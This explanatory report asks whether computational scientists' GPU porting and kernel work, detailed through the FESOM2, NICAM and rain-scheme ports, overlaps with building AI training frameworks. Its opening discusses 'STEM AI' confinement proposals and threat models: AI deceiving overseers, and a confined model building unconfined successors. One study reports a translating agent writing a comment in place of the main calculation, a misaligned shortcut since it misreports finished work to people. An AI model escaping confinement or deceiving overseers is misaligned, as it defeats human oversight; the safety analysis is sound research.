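# Which scientific-computing tasks use the skills that build AI training frameworks

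## The restricted science system and the work it would be asked to do

Scientific computing is the use of computers to work out how physical, chemical or biological systems behave, such as how an ocean current moves or how air flows over a wing. The largest of these calculations run on supercomputers, which split the work among thousands of processors, and making them run well is called high-performance computing (HPC). AI developers train large neural networks on similar machines, using software called training frameworks, such as Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed. These frameworks also have to split one calculation among many processors and coordinate their work. People who have worked in HPC tend to find parts of building a training framework familiar, and vice versa.

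Some researchers have suggested building AI systems that work only on scientific and engineering problems (restricted science systems), in the hope that such a system would be safer than a general one, partly because it would know little about building AI. But if the ordinary work of a computational scientist requires the same knowledge as building AI, a system that can do the science may be able to do the AI engineering too.

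### STEM AI and the second worry

Hubinger (2020) named the idea "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which inspect the inside of a neural network, to check that its reasoning stayed confined to those problems. The aim was to keep the system from modelling humans, because a system with no detailed picture of human behaviour should be much less able to deceive the people who oversee it.

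Hubinger took this rationale from an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, *Thoughts on Human Models*. In their example, an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system models what people approve of, the design's looking good is weaker evidence that it is good, because the system may have fitted its output to the inspectors. They also argue that ordinary bugs are more dangerous in a system that knows a lot about human preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract tasks carry some information about the people who set them, and that it is not obvious how to put a system without human models to good use.

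Hubinger also had most doubt about usefulness. He rated each of his eleven proposals on four criteria. He thought STEM AI would probably fail in the limit on outer alignment (whether a model that perfectly met its training objective would be desirable). He thought the absence of human modelling might help with inner alignment (whether training produces a model that pursues that objective). He left open whether training on STEM problems alone could keep pace with other ways of building AI. He saw that confinement might massively limit what the finished system could do, but also that a single success in a field like protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than any other form of advanced AI. The system would be of little use for making later AI systems safe, because its own safety comes from not modelling people.

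Any restricted system would also have to compete with general ones that researchers already use. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of 506 researchers who program with generative AI, 61.7% named ChatGPT as their main tool.

Leaving out human models does not address a separate worry, which is that the system may know how to build AI. A system could know nothing about psychology and still know how to make a training run go twice as fast. With that knowledge it could help its developers, or a thief with a copy of it, train a successor sooner or at lower cost. A more capable successor could do the same again, and the safety checks people had made on each system might not hold for the next. The restriction itself would also be at risk, since a system that can train a network on physics can train one on anything. Hubinger gives two related warnings, that a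 model confined to its sandbox could create other models that are not confined, and that the technology a STEM AI produced could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned.

Neither warning is about training frameworks, and Hubinger's definition would allow them, because spreading a calculation over ten thousand processors is an engineering problem that doesn't involve people. Keeping a science system ignorant of AI development as well as of people therefore requires a second restriction, perhaps data filtering, which removes documents on a subject before training. This raises a difficulty like the one Kumar and Garrabrant saw with human models, because scientific tasks may contain information about AI engineering, just as puzzles contain information about the people who set them. Whether scientific tasks do contain it depends on what scientists would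 ask the system to do.

### What a computational scientist asks for

Scientists spend much of their week on software, and did so long before AI assistants. Wilson (2009), writing in *American Scientist*, reported that scientists who answered a web survey spent 30% of their working time developing software and another 40% using it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, 84% of respondents programmed at least weekly. Most of this work is not supercomputing. The common languages in that survey were Python (70.4%) and R (56.3%). Only 15.0% used C++, the language of much large-scale parallel code, and fewer used Fortran, the traditional language of climate models. A biologist who fits a regression in R on a laptop needs nothing that a training framework also needs. The survey under-represents scientific programmers whose needs do overlap, since only 2.0% of respondents were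 research software engineers, but they are still a minority of scientific users.

Suppose that one of that minority is an oceanographer whose group runs a Fortran model written for ordinary processors. Her computing centre has a new machine that gets most of its speed from GPUs, graphics processors with thousands of small arithmetic units that apply one operation to many numbers at once. She first asks an assistant to port the code, which means rewriting it to run on the new machine. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR) is testing language models on this job in its project *Exploration of Large Language Model (LLM) Tools*, because moving millions of lines of code to another language is a large investment. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026) reports such a port of the ocean model FESOM2.

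The ported code works but is slow. One loop, which computes how the current carries heat and salt, takes a third of the running time, and she asks for a faster version.

Next she wants a finer grid, which needs 500 GPUs. A supercomputer consists of nodes, separate computers joined by a fast network. With four GPUs per node, she needs 125 nodes. A program on one node cannot directly read another node's memory, so hers has to run as 500 processes that send each other messages. Each process has a number called its rank, and people also call the process itself a rank. MPI, the Message Passing Interface, is the standard way for scientific programs to send these messages. To start the run, she writes a script that specifies how many nodes she wants and for how long. She submits it to the job scheduler, a program such as Slurm that decides which job runs on which nodes and when.

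The oceanographer then waits in a queue for her job to start. Scientists interviewed for *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015) accepted queues for their real runs but were annoyed at having to queue for a quick test, even in the queue that computing centres reserve for debugging. One of them missed using a workstation, where a programmer can change a line and try again at once. When the oceanographer's job starts, it runs for forty minutes and then stops producing output. No error message appears, and the scheduler still lists the job as running. Her last request of the week is to find out why it hangs.

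Help-desk records show a more routine mix of requests. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,174 answers that a support assistant at Argonne National Laboratory gave to users. Among the questions it handled badly, the five largest groups concerned job and node counts, outbound network access, login and job submission. *Before the Ticket* (Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella, 2026) found that many tickets at Purdue University called for changes to accounts, allocations or storage that only staff can make. An assistant could deal with most of these requests using the centre's own manual, without understanding parallel programming. These records probably understate the harder work, because people bring a help desk the problems they expect it to fix, and Argonne's list covers failures rather than all questions.

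There is also no clear boundary between support work and the harder kind. In Jiang and colleagues' design, a ticket that can't be resolved from the documentation may go to an agent that reproduces the user's failing job on the real machine and repairs it, using at most three build attempts and one node-hour. That would be the same work the oceanographer asked for. Jiang and colleagues have built the part that prepares such a ticket, but the agent has not yet run a job.

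A system that avoided all this could still help with equations, data analysis and small programs, but the ban on human modelling already removes much of what it could otherwise offer. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) reports that scientists at a research-software workshop listed 34 uses of language models for human-language tasks and 22 for coding. The group was small and self-selected, but a STEM AI would presumably be poor at tasks such as making a letter sound professional, so coding would be a large part of what it could do for them.

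### A time step and a training step

A fluid simulation divides a region of air or water into cells, often many millions of them, and stores a few numbers for each, such as velocity, pressure and temperature. It then advances all of them by a short interval, computes again from the new values, and repeats this for as long as the run lasts. Heat spreading along a single line of cells is about the simplest case. The new temperature of cell *i* is

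T_i(new) = T_i + c × (T_(i−1) − 2T_i + T_(i+1))

where *c* depends on the material, the width of a cell and the length of the time step. Each cell needs its own value and those of its two neighbours. If rank 7 holds cells 7,001 to 8,000, it can compute nearly all of them alone, but for the two at the ends it needs the value of cell 7,000 from rank 6 and of cell 8,001 from rank 8. So before every step neighbouring ranks swap their edge values, a procedure with the name halo exchange. In three dimensions they swap the faces of blocks.

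Simulating fluids usually adds a step that is not local. In many models, the pressure or sea-surface height at each point depends on the whole region, so the program has to solve a large system of equations for it. The solver starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly. For each improvement, the program sums a few numbers across all ranks to determine how far to move the guess and whether it is good enough. This operation is an all-reduce, which sums values over all ranks and gives every rank the result. It is one type of collective, a communication step that involves a whole group of ranks. FESOM2 uses this type of solver to find its sea-surface height. Once the solver finishes, each rank updates its cells and the next time step begins.

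A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights, of which a large language model has billions. In the simplest way of training on many GPUs, every rank holds a full copy of the weights and takes its own share of the training examples. It first runs the forward pass: it puts its examples through the formula and computes the loss, one number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. It then works backwards through the formula with the chain rule of calculus to get the gradient, which states for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Since the ranks had different examples, they now hold different gradients. They sum them with an all-reduce (often a ring all-reduce, in which each GPU passes pieces of the array to the next) and divide by the number of ranks, *P*. Every rank then makes the same update,

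w(new) = w − η × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_P) / P

where *w* stands for the weights, *g* for the gradient from each rank and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. All the copies agree again and the next batch of examples comes in.

| | One time step of a fluid simulation | One training step of a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Each rank holds | its part of the region | a copy of the weights, and its own examples |
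| Local calculation | rate of change in each cell, from nearby cells | forward pass, then gradients |
| Exchange between ranks | edge values with neighbours; sums over all ranks inside the solver | sum of the gradients over all ranks |
| Update | cell values move forward in time | weights move against the gradient |
| Signs that it works | conserved mass and energy; agreement with measurements or an older code | falling loss; good results on unseen examples |

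The two are more alike in one respect when a network is too large for one GPU. The framework then has to divide the weights as well, for instance by giving each rank a few consecutive layers. Each rank passes intermediate results to the next, so messages go between neighbours, as they do in a halo exchange.

The updates share some mathematics too. The heat formula becomes unstable when *c* exceeds one half, and gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss becomes unstable when η exceeds two divided by the curvature of the bowl. The same theorem gives both limits, but it is of little help in training large networks, where engineers set the learning rate mostly by experiment. The two programs also sum very different amounts of data. A sum inside a pressure solver may involve a single eight-byte number, while the gradients of a network with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 14 gigabytes.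 The collective has the same name and meaning in both programs, but making it fast requires reducing delay in the solver and moving data quickly in the training run.

### What counts as the same skill

Two tasks use the same skill if knowledge acquired for one lets a system do the other without further training. A restricted science system would learn from scientific codes, so the relevant transfer is from those codes to training frameworks, not the reverse. Reading a manual during the task does not count as training. Argonne's assistant already looks up passages to answer each question, and a restricted system would probably work similarly. A system that knows MPI has the skill if it can write the communication for a training run after looking up the function names in NCCL, NVIDIA's library of collective operations for GPUs.

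The easiest evidence to find is that both groups use the same libraries and tools, though people can use the same tools for different work. Shahin and Alsmadi (2026), in *HPC-LLM*, built a support assistant for researchers by fine-tuning a small language model (training it further) on material about clusters. They included documentation on Slurm, MPI and CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs, along with PyTorch, the library in which many people write neural networks. About 50 of their question-and-answer pairs give advice on GPUs, including how to split a network's training among several of them. Evidently they expected researchers on one cluster to ask about both HPC tools and neural networks. But they scored answers largely by similarity of wording and by the number of HPC terms, and none of their eleven categories of test question was devoted to training networks. Their results therefore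 cannot show whether learning about MPI made the model any better at PyTorch.

Evidence that the procedure is the same is more informative, because it concerns what a person does and why. The solver's sum and the gradient sum are both all-reduces, and both can hang because one rank has taken a different path through the program and never joins the collective, so the others wait indefinitely. In both cases, whoever traces the fault has to find that rank. The reasoning is the same even if the tools differ, with MPI in the ocean model and NCCL in the training run. Comparing procedures doesn't show how much else the second task requires, or whether an AI system would notice the similarity.

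Measuring performance on both tasks addresses that directly, but clean measurements are hard to get. General AI systems have learned from both physics codes and training frameworks, so one that does well at both tasks may have learned each separately. A clean test would train a system on scientific software with everything about neural-network training removed, then ask it to write part of a training framework. Without that test, uneven results are more informative than even ones. If a system wrote correct halo exchanges but could not write a working gradient sum, that would show that knowing how to write the first is not enough to write the second.

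## Moving a climate or fluid code to GPUs

Porting a Fortran ocean model to a GPU involves turning its loops into kernels, small programs that thousands of threads execute at once, each on its own cell or column of the ocean. A GPU usually has its own memory, separate from the main memory of the CPU (the host), so the port also has to put the data where the kernels can reach them. The work mostly goes in this order: settle on which version of the model to move, translate it, check it against the original, move its data onto the GPU, measure where the time goes, and speed up the slow parts.

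### Directives, Kokkos or JAX

Her group first has to choose a way of writing GPU code. The heat formula for a line of cells shows how the main options differ. OpenACC is a set of directives, annotations that a programmer adds to existing code. The Fortran loop stays as it is, with one extra line above it:

```
!$acc parallel loop
do i = 2, n-1
  Tnew(i) = T(i) + c*(T(i-1) - 2*T(i) + T(i+1))
end do
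```

A compiler with OpenACC support turns this loop into a kernel, and other compilers treat the first line as a comment. OpenMP, an older set of directives for multi-core processors, now supports GPUs in much the same way.

Kokkos, a library that began in the US national laboratories, requires a rewrite in C++:

```
Kokkos::parallel_for(Kokkos::RangePolicy<>(1, n-1),
  KOKKOS_LAMBDA(const int i) {
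    Tnew(i) = T(i) + c*(T(i-1) - 2*T(i) + T(i+1));
  });
```

Kokkos is a performance-portability layer, so the same source code can run on processors from several makers. A build-time setting determines whether each loop compiles for a CPU, for NVIDIA GPUs (through CUDA) or for AMD GPUs (through HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA).

In JAX, a Python library, the loop disappears and the programmer writes arithmetic on whole arrays:

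```
inner = T[1:-1] + c*(T[:-2] - 2*T[1:-1] + T[2:])
```

The XLA compiler generates the kernels from that line. Programmers can also write GPU code entirely in Julia, a newer language for numerical work.

Directives change the existing code least. *Astrophysics on GPUs* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding OpenACC to a Fortran code of about 100,000 lines, and *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code* (2026) also credits directives with keeping the source close to the original. According to Koldunov and colleagues, however, performance tends to depend on one particular compiler. An earlier project added OpenACC to parts of their ocean model, FESOM2. Those parts ran much faster, but the result was hard to maintain and to get working on other machines. *Astrophysics on GPUs* is more optimistic about portability because several free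 compilers now support OpenACC.

Kokkos avoids the dependence on one compiler, but the usual objection is that everything has to be rewritten. Teams in the United States have done this for the atmosphere model SCREAM and the ocean model Omega. AI assistants matter mainly for this objection, because it is much easier to choose a rewrite that takes weeks than one that takes years. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro, 2026) describes moving the Japanese atmosphere model NICAM, which already had OpenACC directives, to Kokkos so that it would run on AMD GPUs as well as NVIDIA's.

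Scientists have mostly used JAX and Julia for new models, such as the ocean models Veros and Oceananigans, which get their GPU support from the language. Linck, Dennis and colleagues at NSF NCAR instead tried translating old Fortran into JAX (*Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX*, 2026). They have so far published results for one component, the Kessler scheme, which computes how cloud water turns into rain.

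### Fixing the configuration

A mature climate model contains far more code than any one run uses. The FESOM2 distribution has about 269,000 lines, and the configuration that Koldunov and colleagues ported uses about 74,000 of them. Compile-time switches and a settings file determine which parts are active. The AI assistant often mistakenly followed branches that the run never reaches, or copied a default from the source code when the experiment's settings file overrode it.

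They dealt with this by first writing a plain C version that contained only the one configuration. Ren and colleagues also ported only selected options, which is one reason about 140,000 lines of Fortran became 35,000 lines of C++. A group that uses directives can postpone choosing which options to port, since any loop without an annotation still runs on the CPU. Porting only some options also leaves work for later. The new FESOM2 cannot yet write the files needed to restart a run, and it lacks several physics packages that coupled climate simulations use.

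### Translating the Fortran

Koldunov and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.7. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files, runs commands and continues from the results. The C version came to about 20,000 lines, with commits (saved changes) on 10 days, and the Kokkos version to about 31,000 lines, with commits on 7 days. These day counts do not measure how many hours people spent.

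A direct translation from Fortran to GPU code can introduce errors in the numerics and, at the same time, errors in the order in which parallel operations run. Translating to C first separated the two. The C code had no GPU parallelism, so any error in it had to come from the translation. Koldunov and colleagues also expected a language model to handle C better than Fortran, because C is more common in training data.

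The most important instruction was to translate line by line and never simplify or improve anything. The assistant could make only mechanical changes, such as counting array elements from 0 (as C does) instead of from 1. Koldunov had tried the port once before without this rule, and small improvements had ruined it. One replaced a lookup table for vertical mixing with a formula that gave values of the wrong size. Another simplified the calculation of how heat and salt change water's volume, which made the depth of the surface layer wrong. Each change gave plausible output, so the error took a long time to find. Under the line-by-line rule, any difference from the Fortran results is a bug in the port, and nobody has to consider whether the physics ought to have changed.

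Ren and colleagues skipped the intermediate language and had Claude Code, this time mostly with the newer model Fable 5, translate NICAM straight into Kokkos, one module at a time. The recorded work, which included some scripts for plots and analysis, took 23 active days and would have cost about US$5,589 at list prices. The old directives helped by marking which loops could run in parallel. But they also led the agent to try to carry over memory hints written for a Fujitsu machine, and Ren and colleagues had to remove these hints.

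The NICAM port shows that the direct route can work, but it isn't the controlled comparison of the direct and staged routes that Koldunov and colleagues had called for. NICAM's Fortran was tidy, most of its arrays had the same layout, and someone had already prepared it for GPUs. FESOM2 divides the ocean into irregular triangles, with temperatures at the corners and velocities on the triangles, and the assistant repeatedly confused the two locations. The NICAM port also used a newer AI model, which may have helped.

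### Checking the port against the original

Even a correct translation will not give the same numbers as the original. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A new compiler or a GPU changes the order of many sums. The simulated ocean is chaotic, so these small differences grow until two runs have eddies in different places. The developers need a way to tell these differences from mistakes in the translation.

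Koldunov and colleagues varied the standard of agreement by stage. They compared the C version with the Fortran statistically, over five simulated years. The five-year mean surface temperatures differed by 0.006 °C (root mean square), and the deep ocean in the two versions did not diverge. Sea-ice velocity matched least well, with a correlation of about 0.92. For the move from C to Kokkos, they required CPU results to be identical in every binary digit. This was possible because the same compiler built both versions and both did the arithmetic in the same order. The Kokkos version met this standard over a full simulated year (17,280 steps). They checked the GPU results statistically again.

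Their checks ranged from single kernels to runs of several years. For the kernel checks, the C version of each kernel stays in the program as its "twin". When a developer switches the check on, the model runs both versions on the same live data, records the largest difference and continues with the Kokkos result. On a CPU the permitted difference is zero, so a single mistyped coefficient shows up immediately. Before each commit that affected the GPU, they also ran the realistic model for twenty steps and compared every field with the CPU result. A real bug typically produced a difference about a thousand times larger than normal rounding did.

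These checks detect errors but don't locate them, so the assistant also built tools to find the cause. One records a few values after each of the roughly seventeen parts of a time step, in both the Fortran and the port, and a script reports the first part where the two versions differ. Another gives one routine the same input in both versions, which shows whether the routine is wrong or only received slightly wrong input. Switches turn off whole subsystems, such as sea ice or the wind, so that a few short runs can narrow down the location of a fault. Range checks stay on permanently. One reported ice seven million metres thick where the air temperature read as zero kelvin, because a routine was reading memory that no other routine had filled.

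The most expensive error got past the short tests. FESOM2 steps forward in time with a version of the Adams–Bashforth scheme, which combines the current rate of change *f* with the previous one:

new value = old value + Δt × [(1.5 + ε) × f(now) − (0.5 + ε) × f(before)]

The small offset ε adds damping, without which some waves slowly grow. The Fortran code uses ε = 0.1, but the port used 10⁻⁹, which gave effectively no damping. The error had no visible effect at the short time step that the developers used for quick tests, but at the normal, longer step, the central Arctic became unstable after about 110 simulated days. A comment in the code stated the wrong value as fact, and several working sessions passed before anyone checked it. Koldunov and colleagues then required every claim about a constant in the Fortran to cite the file, line and value.

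Halo exchange caused a similar delay. Each rank keeps copies of its neighbours' edge cells, and the Fortran code often computes values for these copies as well as its own cells to avoid a later exchange. For two coefficients that govern how air and sea exchange heat and moisture, the port computed values only for the rank's own cells. Neighbouring ranks then calculated slightly different values for the ice, and so for the wind stress on the water at their shared borders. The model still ran with a time step of 500 seconds but failed at 1,800. The tool that found the fault copies a field, runs a halo exchange on the copy and reports any values that change, since those must have been out of date.

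Other groups have set the tolerance differently. Linck and colleagues compiled the original Fortran in 22 ways, using compilers from four makers and various settings, and got 15 different sets of results. They took the largest difference between any two builds as the limit on how far a translation could differ from the Fortran. Translations by four language models passed for every output, with differences between 42% and 87% of the limit. The test covers one call of one scheme on one set of inputs, so it could miss an error in a rarely used branch.

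For NICAM, Ren and colleagues ran the old Fortran model and the new model 100 times each for ten simulated days, changing the starting temperatures by at most 10⁻¹⁰ degrees. They measured each run's distance from the average of the Fortran runs, in units of those runs' spread, and in both models 95.3% of the values were within two units. Before that, a short run of the whole model had exposed an error that every test of single routines had missed. Those tests read the surface temperature from a file, so they did not reveal that the code to compute it at start-up was missing. The ensemble test covers whole-model behaviour well, but an error like FESOM2's damping constant, which took 110 days to appear, could pass a ten-day test.

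### Keeping the data on the GPU

Koldunov and colleagues placed each of FESOM2's 126 long-lived arrays in a Kokkos container that holds one copy in host memory and one on the GPU. They could then move kernels over one at a time while the model kept running, and copy a field across only when a kernel needed it. When every kernel was on the GPU, the model turned out to be about 3.8 times slower, node for node, than on CPUs. (A GPU node had four NVIDIA A100s, and a CPU node had 128 cores.)

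The kernels ran for only about 7% of each time step. Copying whole fields between the GPU and the host took roughly three quarters of the step, mainly because of the halo exchange. To send a thin strip of edge values to a neighbour, the program copied the entire field to host memory, exchanged the strip there and copied the entire field back. The fix was to keep the fields on the GPU and send the strips directly between GPUs.

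| State of the port (largest mesh, four GPU nodes) | Seconds per time step |
|---|---|
| All kernels on the GPU, halos exchanged through the host | 16.27 |
| Three-dimensional halo fields stay on the GPU | 6.12 |
| Salinity, density and vertical velocity stay there too | 3.80 |
| Fields of the eddy scheme stay there too | 3.46 |
| The GPU also computes heat and wind at the surface | 2.68 |
| Kernels read memory in a better order; two more large fields stay on the GPU | 1.47 |
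| Column solver reuses its scratch storage | 1.27 |

At 2.68 seconds the GPU node was 1.6 times faster than the CPU node, although almost all the arithmetic was the same as before.

Keeping two copies of every field also creates a new kind of bug, in which one copy is out of date. In FESOM2, a routine on the host kept reading an old copy of the velocity after the current one had moved to the GPU. The error did not show up on the small test mesh and appeared only when the model had active sea ice. Switching off the suspected copies one by one did not help, because each change also altered the timing on the GPU and therefore the order of the sums. Overwriting the host's copy of each suspected field with "not a number", a special value that spoils any calculation that uses it, did work. For three of the four fields nothing changed, so no routine on the host was reading them. Overwriting the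 fourth caused an immediate failure, which showed that a routine on the host was still reading it.

Leaving out data transfers can also make a speed-up look larger than it is. The fastest JAX version of the rain scheme, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, processed a million columns of air in 153 milliseconds, 357 times faster than the Fortran running on only one CPU core. Including the transfers adds about a second and reduces the speed-up to roughly 46 times. A full model on the GPU would avoid most of these transfers by keeping the data there between steps, but a group that ports one routine and calls it from Fortran would have to move the data on every call.

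Newer hardware reduces the problem. The link between the CPU and GPU in NVIDIA's GH200 is about fourteen times faster than the older kind of connection. Koldunov and colleagues ran the same code on several machines, and they think the faster link explains much of the GH200's lead.

### Profiling and optimising

A profiler records when each kernel and each copy starts and ends. Ordinary timers in FESOM2 measured each phase of the model as a whole, without separating arithmetic from copying, so they could not have shown that the kernels were mostly idle. The developers also had to profile on the large production mesh, because the small test mesh had different bottlenecks.

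With most of the copying gone, the kernels limited the speed. The assistant rearranged them so that neighbouring threads read neighbouring places in memory, which lets the GPU fetch the values together. It also changed the solver that works down each column of water to reuse its scratch storage, so that the column stays in fast memory. These and other changes cut the step from 2.68 to 1.27 seconds. The largest single gain in this phase, 18%, still came from keeping two more big fields on the GPU. In a controlled test, the solver change gave a gain of only 2%, less than the last two rows of the table suggest, because those times come from separate runs.

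Three standard improvements gave no useful gain and were removed. One of them, sending messages while the kernels compute, failed because the waiting came from uneven work across ranks. On the larger meshes, the finished model runs 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on a GPU node than on a CPU node. A small mesh gains only on one or two nodes because each GPU has too little work. All the optimisations had to leave the CPU results bit-identical, which ruled out mixed precision (using shorter number formats where they suffice). Mixed precision would probably help because many ocean kernels do little arithmetic for each byte they read.

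Correct translations of the rain scheme varied widely in speed. All four language models produced accurate JAX, but the version from Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, processed the columns one after another, and five repair attempts did not change that. It took 6.3 seconds for 10,000 columns, compared with 0.5 seconds for the Fortran on one core and 0.003 seconds for Gemini's version. A test of numerical accuracy alone would have rated all four as equally good. Hand-tuned OpenACC code was faster than Gemini's version for small problems, about equal at 10,000 columns, and nearly five times slower at a million.

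Kokkos made it easy to run a code on another maker's GPUs, but making it fast there took more work. FESOM2 compiled for the AMD GPUs of the Finnish supercomputer LUMI and gave correct results at 8.7 seconds per step. The code that kept halos on the GPU was inside a check for NVIDIA's CUDA, so the AMD build skipped it. Replacing this with a more general check took less than a day and cut the time to 3.4 seconds per step. On a GH200, a standard NICAM run took 81 seconds with OpenACC and 47 with Kokkos. The Kokkos version took 53 seconds on AMD's MI300A, even though that chip has more memory bandwidth. It may have been slower because it still used block sizes chosen for NVIDIA GPUs.

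### What people did, and what fails without them

In the FESOM2 port, the assistant read, translated, debugged and profiled the code, and it made edits without needing approval for each one. The human experts set the strategy and reviewed plans and changes. They also decided where the port could depart from the Fortran. For example, they redesigned the code that writes output. Most importantly, they recognised errors in the physics that the checks had flagged without showing the cause. The whole project did not fit in one session, so the assistant kept files with the plan, the lessons so far and the next task, and started each new session from them.

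For NICAM, people sent the agent 797 instructions, and it wrote code faster than they could read it. In *Structuring agentic AI for HPC code modernization*, Marinov and Sfiligoi (2026) describe moving a 60,000-line mechanics code from Fortran to C++. They found AI tools inadequate on their own, but succeeded after giving the tools handmade examples, keeping each session small and making sure the program could always be built.

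Gupta, Kamalakkannan and colleagues (2025), in *From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos*, tried to do a much smaller task without people. They used separate AI agents to translate, compile, run, test, repair and optimise five benchmark kernels of 129 to 230 lines each. For each version, the workflow allowed up to 20 repairs for compilation errors, 20 for crashes and 10 for wrong results, followed by five rounds of optimisation. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini-high completed every kernel on three kinds of GPU. Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick exceeded the limits and completed none. A poster on the same workflow, by Gupta, Kamalakkannan and colleagues (2025), *From Legacy to Portable*, reports a cost of under US$3.50 per kernel.

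The quality of the translated code varied a good deal. For two of the kernels, GPT-5's best versions ran on an A100 at 70% and 78% of the speed that memory bandwidth allows. For a Fourier transform, where the difficulty is moving data efficiently, its best version reached only about 6%. The translating agent sometimes wrote a comment in place of the main calculation, until it was instructed not to. For one kernel, which uses random numbers, the test checked only that the output was not zero, so passing it is little evidence that the code was correct. Gupta and colleagues ran each combination once, and acknowledge that the models may have seen these well-known kernels in training.

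Marzlin, Ghenai and Dauptain (2026), of the French scientific-computing research centre CERFACS, also removed the feedback in *LLMs Evaluation for Fortran HPC Code Generation and Translation*. They gave 45 models one attempt at each task, reasoning that a PhD student who gets a bad first answer will write the code without help. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, passing 60.4% of 164 small Fortran problems, while the best open models passed 41.5%.

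They also set 13 translations from OpenACC to OpenMP, and the models got 39.4% of 650 attempts right. About a quarter did not compile, and 18% still contained OpenACC directives. The models struggled with sums over an array and with loops that overwrite their own input, where the programmer must specify that the data be copied both to the GPU and back. Commercial models averaged 82% on the translations and open models 29%, but the open model GPT-OSS 120B got all 13 right. Many owners of scientific codes can use only open models that run locally, because they are not allowed to send confidential code to an outside company.

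On the Fortran problems, general models averaged 16.4%, models specialised in code 11.2%, and two models specialised in Fortran 6.4%. The Fortran models may have scored lowest because of their size, since they had 3 and 6.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the best general models. The result is therefore not clear evidence against training a system on science alone.

Agents that can compile and test their code do much better than models given a single attempt. *ParaCodex* (2026) describes an agent that plans data movement first and then works from profiles. It produced correct OpenMP code for all 31 kernels that remained after its developers excluded five, and 25 ran faster than the reference versions. Careful preparation also helped older models such as ChatGPT 4o and Llama 3. *LLM-Driven Fortran-to-C/C++ Portability for Parallel Scientific Codes* (2025) rated more than 95% of the over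 1,650 programs they generated as well ported, but the longest original code was only a little over 200 lines.

### Which steps a training framework also needs

None of these studies looked at training frameworks, so the comparison here is an inference from what the two kinds of program do.

| Step | Shared with training-framework work | Specific to science |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the configuration | Tracing options through a large code | Knowing which physics a run uses |
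| Translate | Writing GPU kernels or array code | Reading old Fortran and keeping its numerical scheme |
| Check | Comparing a kernel with a slow reference on the same input | Judging climate statistics over years |
| Move the data | Deciding what stays on the GPU; sending from GPU to GPU | Knowing which routines use each field |
| Profile | Reading timelines of kernels and copies | Choosing a realistic mesh and season |
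| Optimise | Memory order, reuse of storage, NVIDIA and AMD versions | Deciding how much precision the climate needs |

The overlap is clearest in moving data. Developers of a training framework have to keep weights and gradients on the GPU and, if they don't fit, choose what to put in host memory. A gradient sum that went through the host would be slow for the same reason as FESOM2's halo exchange, and an engineer could find either problem with a profiler. An engineer who had fixed one would need to learn very little to fix the other. Experience supporting both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs also carries over, though training frameworks generally have their own layers for this instead of using Kokkos.

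A training engineer would not need to know old Fortran or how to validate physics, such as by checking a simulated deep ocean for drift. The tools underlying the physics checks would still be useful, because comparing a new kernel with its counterpart, or finding the first operation where two versions disagree, works equally well on a layer of a neural network.

The choice of method affects how much a port has in common with building AI training frameworks. People use JAX to train neural networks, so a system that can do Linck and colleagues' translation can already write fast code with one of the main AI development libraries. Their translation did not use JAX's automatic differentiation, which computes gradients. Directives require the least AI-related knowledge, but a programmer who uses them must still control data transfers and read profiles.

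How the work was divided in the FESOM2 port makes this overlap harder to avoid. The experts contributed mostly knowledge of the ocean, which a training framework does not need, while the assistant did nearly all of the work that building a training framework also requires. Koldunov and colleagues also found that the assistant was best at the tasks people find hardest to keep up over a long project, including the test tools and profiling-based optimisation. If a restricted science system could not do those tasks, the oceanographer's group would have to do them by hand.

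## Tuning GPU kernels

The oceanographer's second request was for a faster version of the loop that computes how heat and salt move. Her data are already on the GPU, so the remaining task is to tune the kernel, which means making it produce the same values in less time. Engineers who build training frameworks tune kernels in the same way. They measure the kernel, find out whether memory traffic or arithmetic limits its speed, apply a suitable fix, and measure again.

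### Memory traffic or arithmetic

A GPU moves numbers between its main memory and its arithmetic units, and it calculates with them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the running time. Which one is slower depends mainly on the kernel's arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations it does for each byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline model gives the resulting speed limit:

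attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. On a graph of speed against intensity, a kernel's maximum speed rises in a straight line and then levels off. Kernels under the sloped part are memory-bound, and kernels under the flat part are compute-bound.

The main timings of the FESOM2 port used the NVIDIA A100 GPU. NVIDIA lists the 80 GB version with a memory bandwidth of 2.04 trillion bytes per second and a peak of 9.7 trillion double-precision operations per second. A loop therefore needs 4.8 operations per byte, or about 38 for every eight-byte number, to reach the corner of the roofline. Many loops in an ocean model do far fewer operations per byte.

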